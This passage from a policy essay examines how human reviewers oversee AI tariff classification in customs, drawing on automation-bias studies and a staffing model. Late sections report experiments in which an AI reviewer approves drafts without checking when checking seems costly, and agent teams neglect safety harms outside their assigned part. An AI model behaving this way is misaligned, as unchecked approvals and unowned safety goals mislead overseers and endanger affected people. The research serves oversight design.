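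A large brokerage could find out by using the method from Dane County. It could show the suggested code only for even-numbered entries, then have independent experts classify the products in both groups. The results would be easier to interpret than those of the bail trial, because the experts can determine the right code whatever the broker chose, except where more than one code is defensible. If 4 percent of the suggestions were wrong, 1,000 entries with suggestions would contain only about 40 errors, so the trial would need many entries or some planted mistakes. Assigning whole teams of brokers to one group or the other would be better than splitting by entry number, since a broker who picks up habits from the software on even-numbered entries may repeat them on odd-numbered ones.

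| Evidence | People and tool | Main result | How close it is to classification under a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka | 80 students with a simple cockpit aid | Missed 41% of unannounced events, against 3% without the aid, and followed 65% of wrong instructions | Distant: quick responses and no rule to interpret |
| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc | 2,854 people, including 1,345 civil servants, with performance predictions | No extra deference to algorithms, and selective adherence in one of two tests | Moderate: participants weighed advice against a file |
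| Gaudeul and colleagues | 1,411 professionals with a predictive model from 2023 | Weak reliance, but choices moved towards the model's bias | Moderate: repeated office decisions without legal categories |
| *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* | Child welfare hotline staff with a risk score | Staff followed wrong scores less often | Fairly close: real officials with their own evidence |
| Stevenson and Doleac | Virginia judges with a risk score | Sentences changed, with systematic departures from the recommendations | Moderate: legal decisions based partly on prediction |
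| Ben-Michael and colleagues | Dane County judge with a risk score | Agreement rose by 5.6 points without a gain in accuracy | Moderate: legal decisions based partly on prediction |
| Schwarcz and co-authors | 127 law students with language models | Higher productivity, with more invented material from one of two tools | Fairly close: legal texts and newer tools, but broader tasks |
| Charlotin | Lawyers and self-represented people, mostly with chatbots | 2,334 cases and no rate | Limited: shows missed inventions but not misread rules |

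## Which kinds of review keep a human reading of the rule?

If a brokerage ran that trial and found its brokers accepting wrong codes, it could hide the software's suggested code until each broker had chosen one. A person would then have to read the tariff for every product. But this takes as much work as classifying without software, so the decisions would have to improve enough to justify it.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this order of reading with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, with help from an AI tool. Eleven saw the tool's answers with the X-ray. The other eight had to record their own diagnosis first and could revise it after seeing the tool's answers.

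| | Saw the AI's answers at once | Diagnosed first |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Images for which they called the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

The two accuracy rows cover only findings on which radiologists usually agree. The group that diagnosed first did slightly better when the AI was wrong and slightly worse when it was right, but with so few participants, both differences could be due to chance. An earlier experiment with lay people, which Fogliato and colleagues cite, detected no effect of order.

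Radiologists who made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses afterwards, or about 5 percent of those that conflicted with the AI. The AI was more accurate overall, so they ignored a good deal of useful advice. Both groups spent about 190 seconds on each image, perhaps because the second look was brief.

Reading first therefore seems better for checking software than for getting help from it. A brokerage could have its brokers classify a random sample of products without seeing the code the software chose, and have someone else compare the two answers. This would also give trainees a reason to keep opening the legal notes. But the brokers have to work from the seller's listing or the product itself. The model's summary of the phone film, for example, already calls it self-adhesive, so brokers who relied on it wouldn't be classifying the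 film independently.

### Forced reflection

A tool can also slow people down without hiding its answer completely. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to look at photographs of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75 percent of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to ask for the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first.

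In cases where the AI's suggestion was wrong, people working without AI picked the right ingredient 49 percent of the time. People who saw the suggestion immediately did so 8 percent of the time, and those who had to ask for it, wait for it or make their own choice first did so 27 percent of the time. Requiring one of these steps recovered a little under half of the lost accuracy, but people who had to take them still followed the wrong suggestion 48 percent of the time.

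Across all the meals, forced reflection made almost no difference (57 percent correct, versus 56). Since it helped when the AI was wrong, it probably did some harm when the AI was right. The averages imply that accuracy on those meals fell from about 72 to 67 percent, though that could be chance. The gain and the loss roughly cancel out when a quarter of the suggestions are wrong. If the same effects held for a classifier that is wrong on 4 percent of codes, brokers would introduce more errors than they corrected.

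People found the slower versions more complex, and those who enjoy demanding mental work tended to benefit more. Forced reflection leaves quotas and the fear of blame in place. A 30-second wait on each of 400 codes would add more than three hours to a clerk's day, and a clerk with a quota would probably do another task while waiting.

### Warnings and explanations

Warnings are much easier to provide and are an obvious way to make reviewers aware of automation bias, which is an aim of Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. Wisconsin's Supreme Court lets judges see risk scores only with a set of warnings. *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested those warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience, using fifty past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years.

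Max Planck Law's *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, a summary of the study, reports that the warnings changed people's estimates of the risk but not their bail decisions. Simpler language didn't help, nor did telling people how inaccurate the predictions were. When the researchers added strong graphical warnings, feedback and payment for correct answers, people followed the advice less, but they rejected it more often when it was closer to the truth. A general warning gives people a reason to distrust the machine without helping them find its mistakes.

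Explanations could help with that, but people may not check them. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that people treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, so they trust the answer more even when it is wrong. Their own experiment can't isolate this effect, because everyone who saw a suggestion also got an explanation.

An explanation of the phone film's code could quote the tariff accurately without mentioning that "self-adhesive" was a guess. A more useful explanation would list each fact that decided the code, with its source, so that a broker would see "self-adhesive: not stated by the seller". No published trial seems to have tested such a list with brokers.

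### Planting known errors

Airports have to keep screeners alert even though almost no bag contains a bomb. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews experiments in which people detected a smaller share of targets when 2 percent of images contained one than when 50 percent did. At 2 percent, they also looked at fewer objects and decided sooner that no target was there.

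Many airports therefore project stored X-ray images of weapons onto images of real bags. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* explains that screeners who spot a projected weapon learn immediately that it was a test, and those whose monthly score falls too low have to retrain. The paper's experiments found that planting targets and giving feedback can help people detect rare targets.

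A customs office could plant wrong codes in the same way. Managers would then have a known number of errors for reviewers to find, which the override rate doesn't provide. If the office planted 200 errors in a month and reviewers caught 120, their catch rate would be 60 percent, give or take about seven points. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar measure for AI developers, the share of planted flaws that get past both AI monitors and human reviewers.

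Planted errors have to resemble real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had screeners rate the projected images because visual flaws and implausible scenes could make the images less effective. An office that planted coffee under the heading for vans would learn only that its staff notice absurd codes. Mistakes from earlier blind samples would make better tests.

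The reviewers spend time on fictitious cases, and the office has to withdraw each planted code before anyone pays duty on it. The method can reveal that evidence or authority is missing, but it can't supply either. Cigna's doctors would have failed such a test immediately, because they had no patient files.

### Showing two readings

A tool could also show two competing categories with the best argument for each and recommend neither. In medicine, asking a doctor to explicitly rule out an alternative is a form of forced reflection. Leaving out the recommendation may matter too. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?* reports that adding recommendations changed judges' bail decisions even when the algorithm's predictions stayed the same.

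One could argue that Kingpin is a "doll" because he looks like a man in a suit and dolls can be caricatures, or that he is an "other toy" because of his strange proportions and the story he comes from. An officer would have to choose and record in the file which argument persuaded them, so the importer would have specific reasoning to protest.

Showing officers a second heading, with an argument for each, could catch many errors in the choice of heading. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the right heading was among the system's top three answers in about two-thirds of the cases where its first answer was wrong. But doing this for every product would waste time and might lead officers to reject obvious codes, since a language model can write a fluent argument for a bad one. Both arguments would also rely on the same product description, so an invented fact in it could mislead officers whichever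 argument they preferred. There seem to be no published tests of this format in customs, so an office would have to run its own.

### Sending legal doubts to people

Officers would have more time for such comparisons if the system referred only the cases where they could help. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, found that people made better decisions with an algorithm that advised them only when its advice was likely to help than with one that advised them constantly.

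Low overall confidence is a poor reason to refer an item to an officer, because the seller can settle the doubt about the phone film but not the doubt about the HDMI cable. Referring only the cable saves time. It should also help the officer stay attentive, because a queue of open questions gives an officer more to find than a queue in which one code in 200 is wrong.

Review that relies on a model to report doubt can miss cases, because a model prone to ambiguity collapse may not report any. An office could give the same facts to several models and refer the case when their headings differ, but the models may share a misreading. The office would therefore still need blind samples of the codes that no model flagged as doubtful.

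### Can a second AI system do the checking?

A second model would cost much less than an officer, and it might catch mistakes the first one missed. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30, but together they found 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. That is a bad sign for customs, where an accurate description can leave out that someone is about to remove a van's seats. Litvak also didn't measure false alarms, so the combined list may contain many mistaken objections.

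AI reviewers, too, can approve work without checking it. In *Counting the Bandages*, a 2026 experiment, an AI model reviewed AI drafts that each contained at most one wrong company figure. In almost every review, it checked either nothing or everything, and it switched between the two near the point where the costs stated in the prompt made checking worthwhile. With nine lookups, the reviewer caught every planted error. So whoever sets those costs may also decide whether the reviewer checks anything.

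Dividing the work among several agents creates another problem. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked Claude models to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The task set a safety goal of catching at least 95 percent of cases, but its cost limit made this impossible, so the agents had to choose between the two. In some runs one agent did all the work, while in others a manager agent divided it among eight other agents.

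With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases that the team's software caught was about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. Agents in teams tested the finished system less often and were less likely to fix harm they found, apparently because it lay outside their assigned part. These differences accounted for most of the gap. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when their instructions emphasised safety. The most reliable remedy was to name one agent as safety lead, with the power to change any part of the system, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements.

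In a second task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview's gap was only three points and the evidence for diffused responsibility was weaker. The experiments also covered only one company's models and included no tasks on classifying goods. Still, a customs system could fail this way. One agent fills in the product form, another finds the headings and a third checks the legal notes, but none of them checks whether the film sticks. The office could make one agent responsible for tracing every deciding fact to its source. That agent still couldn't answer to an importer or a court, so an official would have to be responsible for the system.

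### Should institutions justify the system first?

Green doubts that improving the reviewer's job is the right place to start. Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people generally can't do what these policies expect of them. The policies then make flawed systems look acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm those systems cause.

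Green would require an agency, before using an algorithm, to show that it is appropriate for the decision and to give evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the system only with approval. Before using SweetREX, HUD would have had to disclose what "required" meant in the prompt and test whether reviewers noticed the tool's misreadings.

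This would put the burden on the people who choose the system, but approval can't guarantee a lawful reading. Michigan's legislature passed the felony-warrant law and required the matching program, but a court later found that the rule conflicted with federal law. An agency also can't foresee every product that could fit under either of two headings, so some contested cases will appear only after launch, even if the justification was good.

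In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) defends case-by-case review on different grounds. Binns argues that individual justice means assessing a case on its own merits, without generalising from earlier ones, and that only human judgment can do this. On this view, a person may have a reason to look at Walter Barry's file even if the software is very accurate on average.

Binns also recognises that this can conflict with consistency, and that some people may get more human judgment than others. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, gives the example of a hiring manager who weighs a successful candidate's answers carefully but rejects another candidate with a click because of a low automated score. Discretion can also be biased. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) cites research on bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode a low risk score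 more often for Black defendants than for white defendants.

The two positions are easier to reconcile once an agency decides what the person is there to do. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, argue that policymakers should choose that role deliberately instead of just adding a human. An agency can test whether people catch rare software errors, and Green is right to demand evidence that they can. Hearing someone's circumstances and choosing between two defensible readings are different tasks, and people may be good at them even if they are poor at catching errors. Customs needs this kind of judgment mainly for contested readings, since importers of identical goods should pay the same duty.

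### A customs office with 10,000 classifications a day

Suppose a customs office has to classify 10,000 products a day. The numbers in this example are assumptions, except the officers' 5 percent error rate, which comes from the human experts in the HSCodeComp test. Before launching its AI model, the office publishes the model's instructions and the results of a trial on old cases, including how many planted errors its officers caught.

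| Type of case | Cases a day | What happens | Officer time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat product with a reading an officer has approved | 7,500 | Software assigns the code, and officers classify 1% (75) blind | 19 hours |
| New product with clear facts and wording | 2,000 | Software assigns the code, and officers classify 5% (100) blind | 25 hours |
| A missing fact could change the code | 300 | Software asks the importer, then sorts the case again | None at this stage |
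| Contested reading | 200 | Software groups the cases into 40 questions, and an officer decides each one | 30 hours |

A blind classification takes 15 minutes, and a contested question takes 45 minutes. Officers doing blind classifications see the importer's original documents, with photographs or a sample where needed. For contested questions, they see two readings with arguments and no recommendation.

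Suppose the software is wrong on 2 percent of new products and 0.2 percent of repeats. In the blind sample of 175, it makes about two mistakes a day, while the officers make about nine. Most disagreements therefore come from the officers' errors, and treating their answers as correct by default would make the software worse. When the two codes differ, a second officer compares them without knowing which came from the software. At half an hour each, the eleven comparisons take five and a half hours a day.

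The blind sample is good at finding misreadings that affect many products. If officers check a share s of the codes and a misreading affects n of them, the chance that none of the affected codes enters the sample is:

(1 − s)ⁿ

If a misreading affects 20 new products a day, a 5 percent sample has a 36 percent chance of missing all of them on the first day, but less than a 1 percent chance of missing all of them over five days. If the misreading affects one product a month, the sample has a 54 percent chance of missing it for a whole year. To catch rare but expensive mistakes, the office should sample high-duty goods more heavily.

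The office also plants ten test cases a day among the contested questions. In some of them, both arguments rely on a fact that the importer never gave. The ten cases take another seven and a half hours, which brings the daily total to about 87 hours. Each officer does six hours of casework a day, so the office needs 15 officers. Spending five minutes on every code would take 139 officers, each checking 72 codes a day.

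A dispute over which heading covers an HDMI cable could lead to a correction of the system. The software finds two defensible headings and groups all the pending cables of that design. An officer confirms the facts and sends the question to headquarters, which chooses a heading and publishes a ruling with reasons. If the choice would replace an existing ruling or change how the agency has treated such cables, the agency may have to invite comments first.

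The technical staff then add the ruling and its effective date to the system and remove the examples that depended on the rejected reading. They rerun the cable cases, along with similar products whose codes shouldn't change. If an importer later wins in court, the staff repeat these steps for every affected product, not only that importer's.

The office can't publish a ruling on every question. Forty rulings a day over 250 working days would make 10,000 a year, about the rate Justice Souter mocked in *Mead*. Suppose headquarters publishes two a day, on the readings that affect the most shipments or the most duty. Officers decide the other questions shipment by shipment, and the software keeps referring similar cases until headquarters publishes a ruling.

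Even a published ruling may come too late for some importers. Headquarters took nearly eight months to answer the question about Ford's vans, and CBP's computer finalises most entries after 314 days. The office should therefore extend that deadline for every affected entry as soon as an officer refers the question to headquarters.
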